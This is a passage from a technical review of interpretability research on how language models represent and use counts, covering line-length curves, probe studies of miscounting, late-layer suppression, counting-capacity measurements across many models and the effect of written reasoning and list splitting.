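The curve appears in most of these models, but it is simpler than Haiku's and forms later. Three directions usually hold nearly all the variance among the averages, and no model had its best probe in the first two layers. Size does not explain the differences in accuracy. Pythia-410m is far smaller than the largest GPT-2 but predicts newlines more than three times as often, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that Pythia-410m's training data contained more text with fixed line widths. A linear probe's success does not track performance closely either. The probe does poorly on Gemma-3-4B although the Gemma-3 models break lines well, and a probe can sometimes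 recover the right count from a model that answers a counting question wrongly.

All these lines had the same width, so the number of characters remaining was always about 150 minus the count, and a probe for the count would also work for the characters remaining. The helix in the stronger models made one turn about every 155 characters, which may reflect the range of counts in the test more than any fixed property of the models. The study included no interventions.

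Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on the curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Three directions at layer 5 accounted for 97% of the variance among the average activations. Removing them greatly increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions had little effect.

They then tested whether a more regular helix would improve the model by training small additions to its weights in two ways. One version learned to predict newlines. The other learned only to bring the layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix, with no training on the model's output.

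| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on newlines | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, which supports the idea that the helix matters for line breaking. But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the benefit must therefore come from changes that training made outside these three dimensions. The best model's helix was also only slightly more regular than the original's. Llama needs the helix to break lines, but the quality of the helix does not determine how well Llama breaks them.

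In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) give evidence for the comparison step. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in one layer read the target length from the prompt. Each head's output is largest at a different stage of the sentence, and the sum of their outputs is largest just before the end. In this respect, they resemble Haiku's boundary heads.

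The same heads also respond when the prompt does not state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model several random strings of equal length, and it predicted that the next string would end at about the same point. The activations at the delimiter after each string contained the length. When they replaced these activations with ones from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted an earlier end. In the heads' queries and keys, the current position and the target length again lie on two curves with ringing. For two of the three heads, the queries and keys match best when the position and target are about equal.

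The heads were also active near the ends of tweets, cryptographic hashes and table cells in ordinary text. The researchers picked these examples by hand from the strongest activations and did not intervene on them, so it is less certain that the model relies on the heads there.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a much smaller transformer to break lines at one fixed width. The curve appeared suddenly, just as the line breaks became accurate. Removing the directions that represent the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed. Because the width was fixed, the network never had to compare its count with a limit inferred from the text.

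### Other ordered quantities

Gurnee and colleagues also found curves with ringing in Haiku for the row and column numbers of tables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) searched for such curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, with mixed results. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity and counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance.

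| Quantity | Directions needed | Probe performance on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation of code | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar propose that a model represents a quantity simply, in one dimension, if it can read the quantity from the current token, and in a more complex way if it must combine information from several positions. Bracket depth does not fit this explanation, because a closing bracket can occur at any depth and the model needs the earlier brackets too, as in Dyck-1. Likewise, a column number depends on the separators earlier in the row.

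The result for brackets may have a simpler explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 differed clearly. A model that only distinguished "inside brackets" from "outside brackets" would also produce activations with most of their variance in one direction. This representation is close to a straight line, unlike Haiku's curve through six dimensions.

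For the size of a number, the averages showed no clear order, though a probe could partly predict the size. Some heads in Qwen3-4B strongly rearranged the averages for indentation while keeping them in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do for characters. The Gemma models rearranged them much less, yet probes predicted the indentation equally well. Bassi and Tomar replaced the main directions with those for other values but measured only the effect on the probe, so their results do not show whether the models use these directions to predict text.

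Curves do seem common for quantities that words express. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports them in Llama-3.1-8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours. Moving the activations along a curve, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

Bhalla and colleagues disagree with Gurnee and colleagues about how features divide a curve. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes produced count features with very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues took as a sign that this division is natural to the model. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders usually split curves into needlessly fine pieces in some places and cover them with several overlapping features in others. Haiku's ten neat features may therefore be specific to character counts or to the crosscoder.

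There is no sign of one general representation of order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that each ordered concept it examined in a pretrained language model has its own subspace. This is compatible with the countdown heads in Llama, which use the same representation of length across tasks but need not use it for months or sizes.

The statistics of language may explain why many of these curves exist. *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* observes that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. It proves that in word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word, this regularity produces the circle of months and the curve of years. The proof does not directly apply to character counts, because a count has no word of its own and attention heads have to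 construct it anew on every line. For counts, the better-supported explanation is still the need to separate many values in few dimensions.

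## Why do models give a wrong count when the right one can be read from their activations?

A model that breaks lines never has to state its count. When prompted to state one, models often fail on very easy cases. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, answers 8 when a list contains the word "apple" ten times, yet a linear probe on its activations recovers the number of apples almost perfectly. Several studies from 2026 report similar gaps and conclude that the models compute the right count but fail to output it. The studies disagree about where the count is lost, and some of their probes would do just as well if they read only the position where the list ends.

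### A count built up item by item

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, studied lists of one to nine fruits, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. The logit lens gave noisy results for numbers, so they built CountScope. It copies the activations of one list item into a short prompt containing a placeholder and a question about how many items there are. The model's answer shows which number those activations encode.

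In a list of identical fruits, the third "apple" produces the answer 3 and the fourth produces 4. The average probability of the matching number was 1.00 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the ninth. In lists of different fruits, this probability fell to 0.69 at the fourth item and 0.12 at the ninth.

To test whether each item adds one to its predecessor's count, the researchers copied the last few items of one list over the first few of another. For example, if the last two items of a list of seven replace the first two of a list of five, a model that continues from the copied count should reach 8 at the next item and give 10 as its final answer. They scored each prediction by averaging the rise in probability of the predicted answer and the fall in probability of the original one, so a perfect score is 1. With two copied items, the score was 0.90 when the question came before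 the list but only 0.16 when it came after. The evidence for a running counter is therefore much stronger when the model reads the instruction to count before the list.

Such a counter needs more layers for larger counts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, small counts became readable at about layer 5 and a count of nine at about layer 16. Hasani and colleagues suggest that this is why models struggle with longer lists.

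The commas carry the count too. The third comma in a list yields the number 4, which matches the position of the next item. Overwriting every comma's activations with those of the first comma lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.75 for identical fruits and 0.97 for different ones. Without commas, Qwen2.5 still counted identical fruits correctly in 97% of cases, but Llama 3 did so in only 19%. Replacing some of the commas with random separators reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy to 8%, so it seems to rely on separators when they are present, even if they are misleading.

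The counter itself can also be wrong. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the model's count at the last apple is 4, not 6. The model keeps a separate count for each kind of fruit and restarts it after a long enough run of other items, though one other item is not enough.

### A late MLP that writes a fixed answer

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models to count ten copies of "apple" separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 were right. Attention was spread over the ten words about as evenly as when one of them was "banana", so it had not collapsed onto a few of the repeated words.

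Venkatesh used the logit lens before and after each part of a layer to find where the wrong answer appears. In layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, the top-ranked number is 12 before and after attention, but 8 after the MLP. The last MLP to write the wrong answer is 87.5% of the way through the network in this model, 93% in Llama-3.2-3B and 86% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Venkatesh describes this as an MLP overwriting a correct count. But the logit lens reading at the input to layer 14 was 12 for every list tested, from 8 to 15 items, so it does not show a correct count being overwritten. The correct count can be read there only with the probe.

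Venkatesh got more direct evidence by removing the MLP's contribution. In the 1B model, he set the layer 14 MLP's output to zero. In the 3B model, he replaced the layer 26 MLP's output with its average over lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 MLP removed | 3B, layer 26 MLP averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
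| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the 1B model, using the averaged MLP corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. The MLP contributes to that model's error, but removing it does not uncover a correct count. The 3B model normally answers 14 for lists of 10 to 12 apples, but with the averaged MLP its answers tracked the list's length to within one. The 3B result is much better evidence that a late MLP masks a usable quantity.

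The error also depends on the prompt's wording and format. The 3B model answered correctly when the prompt began "How many times", and also when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples. The 1B model answered 8 for every repeated word or letter tested but 10 for a repeated "1" or "0". For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper gives conflicting results on whether commas help. Each condition was effectively tested only once, because the ten repeated runs always gave identical outputs.

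In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report a similar late loss when models count how often a letter occurs in a word. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three numbers.

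Probes at the last token of the word were more than 80% accurate in most layers, even for words they were not trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes at the last token of the prompt stayed below 80%, so some of the information was lost before the final layers. The logit lens showed the wrong answer gaining probability over the right one in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last MLP accounted for about 8 percentage points of this gain and the last layer's attention for 9. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the gain came from the last MLP.

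Datta and colleagues measured this on about 100 prompts per model that the model had answered wrongly. The wrong answer must end up ahead on such prompts, so its lead has to appear somewhere even if no component suppresses a correct answer. Activation patching gives some independent support for suppression. Copying the activations of one head in Qwen's last layer from an intact prompt into an altered one lowered the probability of the intact prompt's answer, when it should have raised it. The researchers did not test a repair.

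### Count directions and digit rows

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) attributes the failure to a mismatch between the direction that encodes the count and the output matrix. The output matrix has a row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the model's final vector. If the count varies along a direction perpendicular to the rows for the digits, changing it from three to four does not change any digit's score.

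Garcia gave Qwen3-8B passages that mention cats among other animals and asked for the number of cats. Probes recovered the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions and the rows for numbers averaged 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions, and was at most 0.032 in any layer. A probe for the model's next output token reached 0.115, so closer alignment is possible despite the space's high dimension.

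Two repairs test this explanation. One retrains only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. The other uses LoRA to train small additions to the query and value matrices of every attention layer.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Highest-scoring digit is right | Highest-scoring token is right | Right in free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
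| Attention adapted | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The row repair fails in free generation because the model usually begins its answer with a word. When Garcia allowed the model to generate only digits, accuracy was 59.2%. Adapting attention helps in all three settings. The 83.1% is an average over runs that also trained the model on other tasks, and runs trained only on counting animals reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

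These results show that training can exploit the count, but not that perpendicular directions cause the errors. On more natural prompts, the unmodified model gave the right count 88.7% of the time, although the cosine similarity was still only 0.015. Later layers can evidently convert a count into a form that the output matrix can use. Adapting attention also left the count direction in layer 2 as far from the digit rows as before. The success of that repair does not show that the fault is in attention, because in a comparison with one run each, adapting only the MLPs gave 96.0% accuracy in free generation, while adapting the query and value matrices gave 63.5%.

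Part of the low baseline comes from scoring digits at a point where the model would write a word, rather than from miscounting. For all 600 test prompts, the unmodified model's highest-scoring token was not a digit. In one test of free generation, it tended to start by writing that it needed to count. The digit scores at that point are therefore weak evidence of the count it would eventually give.

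El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, make a similar claim for models that also take images.

### Different errors on identical prompts

If one mechanism caused these failures, different models should make similar mistakes. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested this by giving seven models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt showed a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items, separated by spaces, and asked how many items it contained. The lists used common words, rare words, words from other languages or random strings of letters and digits.

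| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | too high |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | a nearby even number for an odd length |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | a nearby even number for an odd length |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | a nearby even number for an odd length |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | too low |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | a nearby even number for an odd length |
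| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | a few mid-sized numbers, usually too low |

The preference for even numbers can be extreme. Qwen2.5-32B was right on all 20 lists of ten common words but on only one of the 20 lists of eleven. When the researchers supplied the first digit of the answer for an eleven-item list, the model gave "2" a probability of 0.885 as the next digit and the correct "1" a probability of 0.111. The base version was already 47 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones, and instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points.

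The wrong answers here change with the length of the list, so they can't come from a fixed answer of the kind Venkatesh found. Models in the same family can also make different errors. Unlike Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B gave the same mid-sized number for longer lists.

Ait Hou and colleagues then tested whether models with the same error respond to the same repair. They multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5. They chose the layer using half of the failures at odd lengths and tested it on the other half. This corrected 20% of the failures in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B. An earlier trial had suggested about 69% for Gemma, but it used only eight hand-picked failures.

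Even in Qwen, the repair is no real improvement, because in the 32B model it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. The late MLP may therefore have a general bias toward certain numbers, which helps on some lists and hurts on others. The researchers expected the repair to have little effect in Mistral-Small-24B because its wrong answers were widely spread, but it corrected 28% of the model's failures. They cannot yet predict from a model's errors whether the repair will help.

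### Is tokenization to blame?

A common explanation for miscounting is that tokenization hides the units to be counted, by merging letters into one token or splitting a list item into several.

All seven models did better at counting lists of random strings than lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings take up about four times as many tokens per item in fifteen-item lists. Splitting items into more tokens is therefore clearly not enough to make a list hard to count, though random strings are also easier to tell apart, which might offset some harm from the splitting. Tokenization can't explain the failures Venkatesh reported either, because every "apple" was a single token.

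Tokenization is a more plausible explanation for errors in counting letters, which a model never receives separately. Even so, probes on individual tokens in Qwen2.5-3B recovered letter counts with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers, even for tokens they had not been trained on, so the model has learned much of the spelling of its tokens. Tokenization may still make it harder to combine this information across a word and carry it to the end of the prompt, where Datta and colleagues' probes were less accurate.

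### Count or position?

In a list of identical one-token words, the number of words determines where the prompt ends. If the rest of the prompt takes up $p$ tokens and the list has $n$ words, the last token is at position

$$P = p + n .$$

A probe that reads the position $P$ perfectly can also predict the count $n$ perfectly by subtracting a constant, so it would reach an $R^2$ of 1 even on a model that does not count words. Causal transformers can compute position even without position encodings.

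| Study | Data for each probe | Does position give away the count? |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | 13 lists of identical words | yes |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | 520 lists of common words | yes, or nearly so |
| Garcia | 800 training passages | no, count and length vary separately |
| Datta and colleagues | 1,000 words per count, for each letter | no, but longer words contain more of most letters |

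Venkatesh's probes are the least informative. Each was fitted to just one list of each length from 3 to 15, and a linear model can fit almost any set of numbers when there are far more activations than lists. Venkatesh tested each probe on a held-out list, which guards against this problem but doesn't control for position.

The same problem affects the behavioural test. Qwen2.5-3B counts ten apples correctly, but when the fifth item is a banana and the prompt asks for the number of apples, it still answers 10. A model that reported the length of the list would make the same mistake, yet it would pass the test with identical words and have a highly accurate "count" probe.

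Timing is another reason for doubt. Venkatesh's probes read the count in Llama-3.2-1B from the first layer onwards, whereas the item-by-item counter in Qwen2.5-7B needed about 16 layers to reach nine. Such early readability suggests that the probes and the item-by-item counter may be measuring different things. It does not prove that the probes read position, because an attention head can compute a count in one layer by comparing the words with a boundary token.

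Garcia's design is the strongest of the four on this point because it combines each number of cats with different passage lengths, numbers of distracting animals and spacings. A probe at the last token of the prompt gave the right count, after rounding, for 96% of 300 new passages, which it could not have done using position alone.

Hasani and colleagues' grouped lists also separate the two quantities. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the last peach is the ninth item but carries the number 4. On average, CountScope gave the count of each kind a much higher probability than it gave the total.

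Ait Hou and colleagues' tests with random strings provide behavioural evidence. The strings vary in how many tokens they take up, so a list's length gives only an estimate of how many items it has. Qwen2.5-32B still gave the right count for 90% or more of the random-string lists with 12 to 15 items.

The probes generalize poorly to counts beyond their training range. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 common words in Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It predicted about 10 for all of them and was never right. When they trained on all lengths except one between 11 and 14, the probe was right more than 70% of the time on the missing length. This would be expected if counts lie on a curve, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a straight line fitted to one part of a curve soon diverges from the rest. The failure on longer lists may be specific to text.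 *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports that in the image-processing part of vision-language models, quantities remain linearly separable well beyond the range seen in training.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

In the seven models Ait Hou and colleagues studied, probes at the last layer recovered the true length for 85% to 96% of the lists that the model had miscounted, compared with about 7% for probes with shuffled labels. The correct count is therefore present in the activations, but it may have no effect on the number the model outputs.

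The most direct test is to change only the quantity that the probe reads. Ait Hou and colleagues did this for lists of odd length that Qwen2.5-32B had miscounted, setting the probe's reading to the true count, and found no effect. They had more success with a broader change, in which they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answer from those for the true count and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. This corrected up to 33% of the failures in Qwen2.5-32B and 28% in Gemma-2-27B, but it also reduced Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists that it had counted correctly. The model responds to something that differs between the averages, and the probe's direction captures little of it.

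Garcia's experiments do not establish why models give the wrong count. One experiment uses a probe to estimate the count and adds a large bonus to the matching digit's score, which raises accuracy to 98.7%. Because the answer comes from the probe, the result would be the same if the model made no use of the count. Retraining the digit rows or the attention matrices creates a new path from the count to the output, so it cannot show that the original path was blocked.

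Hasani and colleagues' interventions are more convincing because they use the model's own weights to interpret the activations. Besides copying items, the researchers calculated the average difference between, say, the third and sixth items of a list and added it to a third item. The answer shifted towards the intended number, with scores of 0.60 to 0.85, and differences calculated from lists of fruits also worked on lists of animals. These difference vectors mix count with position in the list, but the grouped lists make a pure position signal unlikely. The experiments show how a count can reach the output, but they don't explain why it sometimes fails to, because they mostly concern lists of up to nine items that the model usually counts correctly.

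The best evidence that a usable quantity survives when a model miscounts comes from Llama-3.2-3B. After Venkatesh neutralized one late MLP, the model's answers followed the length of the list. Every word in those lists was "apple", so the quantity could be either the number of apples or the length of the list. Repeating the experiment with other words mixed in would distinguish them.

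## How far can current models count, and does reasoning help?

Most of the miscounted lists described so far had 15 items or fewer, and many of the models were small. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 language models, many of them from 2026, can count. Their prompt gives a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asks how many times "a" occurs. A system instruction tells the model to return only one integer.

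Each model received one question about every length, from one item up to a maximum of 3,000. Each reply could use up to 8,192 tokens, so models with a reasoning mode could work through the count in writing before answering. No model could run code or use any other tool. One line of code could count the sequence, so the measured limits apply only to counting without tools.

### Where models lose count

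Dai and Fan define counting capacity as the length up to which a model returns the exact count more often than not. The first wrong answer is a poor measure of this limit because models make occasional errors. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model was right at some length beyond its first error.

To find it, they try every possible cut in a model's record of right and wrong answers. If $c_1$ of the $n_1$ answers up to the cut are right, and $c_2$ of the $n_2$ answers after it, the log-likelihood of the cut is

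$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big[c_i \ln \hat p_i + (n_i - c_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\Big], \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{c_i}{n_i}.$$

The capacity is the cut with the highest $\ell$ for which $\hat p_1 > 1/2 > \hat p_2$. Suppose a model gets every length up to 50 right except 37, and every length from 51 to 60 wrong except 55. A cut at 36, just before the first error, fails this condition because 14 of the 24 later answers are right. The best cut is at 50, with 98% of answers right up to it and 10% after it. Dai and Fan report a limit only if two accuracy rates fit the results clearly better than a single rate.

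Of the 296 measurements, which count a model's reasoning and non-reasoning settings separately, 256 ended in wrong answers. Among those 256, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. In nearly all of the other 40, the model ran out of output tokens before it answered wrongly, so the result is only a lower bound on its capacity.

Accuracy stays close to 100% until a model nears its limit, then falls quickly. Claude Fable 5, for example, was right about 80% of the time at 313 items but only 20% at 345. In the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, the drop typically spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity. Scoring off-by-one answers as wrong makes the drop look sharper. In two of six open models, at least 80% of the answers just past the limit were within one of the correct count.

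| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Among recent models with only one setting in the catalogue, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Grok 4.6 reached 226. Two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little. The catalogue runs to about August 2026, and models released since then may count further.

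But newer models do not always count further. Capacity fell from about 620 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 158 in Opus 4.7, and Dai and Fan do not identify the cause. Median capacity rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model accepts, grew from 128,000 to a million tokens.

### Symbols, separators and missing hundreds

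A model with a fully abstract counter would count any symbol equally well. Dai and Fan tested this on 16 models with 11 versions of the sequence, changing either the repeated symbol or the separator. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The section sign cut capacity to a third or less in five of the 16 models and made almost no difference in three. The number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within models, so longer tokenized sequences are not the main reason for this variation.

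The models still ranked in much the same order regardless of the symbols. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in log capacity, and differences between encodings for 6%. These shares depend on which models are compared. Among six open models with similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39% and differences between encodings for 30%.

Beyond a model's counting limit, many of its wrong answers are round numbers that it repeats whatever the true count. Others are off by a fixed amount, often a few items but sometimes exactly 50 or 100. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low.

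The same error was common when Dai and Fan asked for the number in English words (31 of 62 errors) or as separate digits (42 of 58), so the model probably isn't reaching the right count and then dropping a digit when writing it. When they asked for only the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 cases, at lengths up to 479. It evidently loses a hundred while keeping the units. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, so the slip may occur in its reasoning text.

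### Inside six open models

Dai and Fan also examined six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters as they answered without reasoning. Linear probes at the last token of the prompt predicted the count with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 at all four depths tested. When rounded to a whole number, the predictions of the best probe in each model were exactly right for 69% to 96% of lengths within the model's capacity. The probes were most exact in early layers.

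Dai and Fan then applied these probes to sequences beyond each model's limit. A perfect probe's reading would rise by one with every added item. Just past the limit, the reading at the earliest layer tested rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. At the last layer, it fell in all six. They conclude that a weakened count signal survives in the early layers, but the later layers no longer turn it into an exact answer. This resembles the late overwriting that Venkatesh proposed.

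As in the earlier probe studies, though, the probes may be inaccurate on longer lists because the counts lie on a curve, or they may be detecting position instead of count.

Dai and Fan mixed the target symbol with others to separate count from position. New probes could read the count and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions, but they recovered the exact count in only 19% to 29% of cases. The original probes failed completely on these sequences, so they probably relied at least partly on position. The models also counted much less accurately, getting 10% to 48% right at counts they handled easily when all the items were identical.

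Interventions give better evidence of what the models use.

| Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Move the final token along the probe's direction to a different count | almost none in any model |
| Replace the final token's whole last-layer vector with one from another prompt | first token of the other prompt's answer in 20 of 20 trials per model |
| Shift the count at every item position, from the middle layers | partly follows the shift in three models, no clear effect in three |
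| Replace the last 8 to 12 items with those of another sequence | often continues from the other sequence's count in the three models tested |

Editing the count at the final token fails for two reasons. First, in most layers the answer is not yet fixed there, and later layers recompute it from the item positions. It becomes fixed only late, for example at layer 19 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b and layer 49 of 52 in Muse Glimmer 30B. Second, by then the answer lies mainly along the directions that the output matrix uses for number tokens, and the probe's direction captures little of it. These output directions also carry the answer when a model copies a number from the prompt, so they are not specific to counting.

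Shifting the count across all the item positions works better because the middle layers still read from those positions. In gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, a shift of ten items would move the answer by about two to five. Random changes of the same size had much less effect on average. Beyond the models' counting limits, shifting the count had almost no effect.

The last edit tests whether a model continues from a stored count. Suppose the original sequence has 20 items, the replacement activations come from a sequence of 30, and the researchers then add five new items. A model that continues from the transplanted count should answer 35 instead of 25. gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 of 13 trials, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. In gpt-oss-20b, activations from a sequence with the same count at different positions changed none of eight answers,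 so absolute position alone does not explain the result. At least in these models, the last few items together carry a running count that the answer depends on.

### Why written reasoning rarely raises the limit

Dai and Fan compared capacity with and without reasoning in the 77 models for which they could confirm that switching reasoning off had worked. The median change was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. The middle half of the models changed by between −3 and +7 items. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Some DeepSeek models had a capacity of 10–15 items without reasoning and 70 or more with it.

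In 16 of the 77 pairs, the reasoning version ran out of tokens before its wrong answers established a counting limit. Quadrupling the maximum number of tokens for these models raised the median gain only from zero to one item. Ten of them still had only a lower bound on their counting limit, so some gains may be larger than measured.

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model cannot match a written note about identical items to its place in the sequence. A model may write "40 so far", but to continue it has to find the forty-first *a*, which looks like every other *a*. A note would help in a chain of links such as "river points to lamp", because the word "lamp" identifies the next link. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of 89 but followed chains of about 300 such links. It also applied 320 additions and subtractions in a row without reaching a limit.

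Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 reasoning texts that led to wrong answers. In 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In 247, the model had counted its own output, for instance by writing a numbered copy of the list that ran past the true end or stopped at a round number. But visible reasoning may not reflect the internal computation, and some providers show only a summary of the reasoning.

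The lack of landmarks cannot be the whole problem, because copying also requires a model to keep its place among identical items, and Claude Sonnet 5 can copy far more items than it can count. When Dai and Fan told it to copy the sequence into a tool call, it was exact up to 448 items, five times its counting capacity. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items, only slightly more than it could count. Copying may be easier because the next item in a verbatim copy is always the same distance back in the text, while written numbers and subtotals keep changing that distance. Copying limits also affect counting with tools, because a program that counts correctly may still receive the wrong number of items if the model has to retype a long sequence for it.

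### Splitting the list into parts

Reasoning helps much more when the list is already divided into parts. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, used vertical bars to divide lists of a repeated word, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". They told the model to write down the count for each part and then add the counts. The parts had 6 to 9 items for the open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

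| Model and list length | Plain list, answer only | Plain list, written steps | Split list, answer only | Split list, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

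Most models needed both the bars and the written steps, but either one alone helped Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably. A version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics also did well on split lists without written steps.

Hasani and colleagues traced the method mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. Its internal count restarts at each bar, and the last item and comma of each part hold that part's count. Setting the activations at those two tokens to zero made the model much less likely to write the correct partial count. Attention heads in later layers transfer the partial counts into the written steps, and the final answer depends on those steps. In one example, the written counts were 7, 4 and 8 in one response and 5, 6 and 3 in another. Swapping the activations for the second count between them changed the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12.

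The restarting count may also explain why splitting a list without written steps often hurts accuracy. On split lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers equaled the size of the largest part. With written steps, most of the remaining errors came from miscounting the parts. Qwen2.5-7B counted every part correctly in only about half of its responses, but it usually added the partial counts correctly.

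The method needs someone to choose parts that the model can count reliably. A model that had to place the bars itself in a sequence of identical items would have to count out each part first. Splitting gives the written notes something to refer to and makes every count smaller, but the experiment does not show how much each effect contributes.

### Counting different records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found large gains from reasoning without any splitting. They scattered up to 20 short records, each giving a score for a city, through texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. Across 12 comparisons, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest texts fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty.

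The researchers found that attention in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B works differently with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, certain heads attend to most of the records at once just before the answer. With reasoning, the model lists the records one by one, and certain heads attend mainly to the next record to be listed. Disabling these heads raised the rate at which the model failed to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Disabling random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and 7 points.

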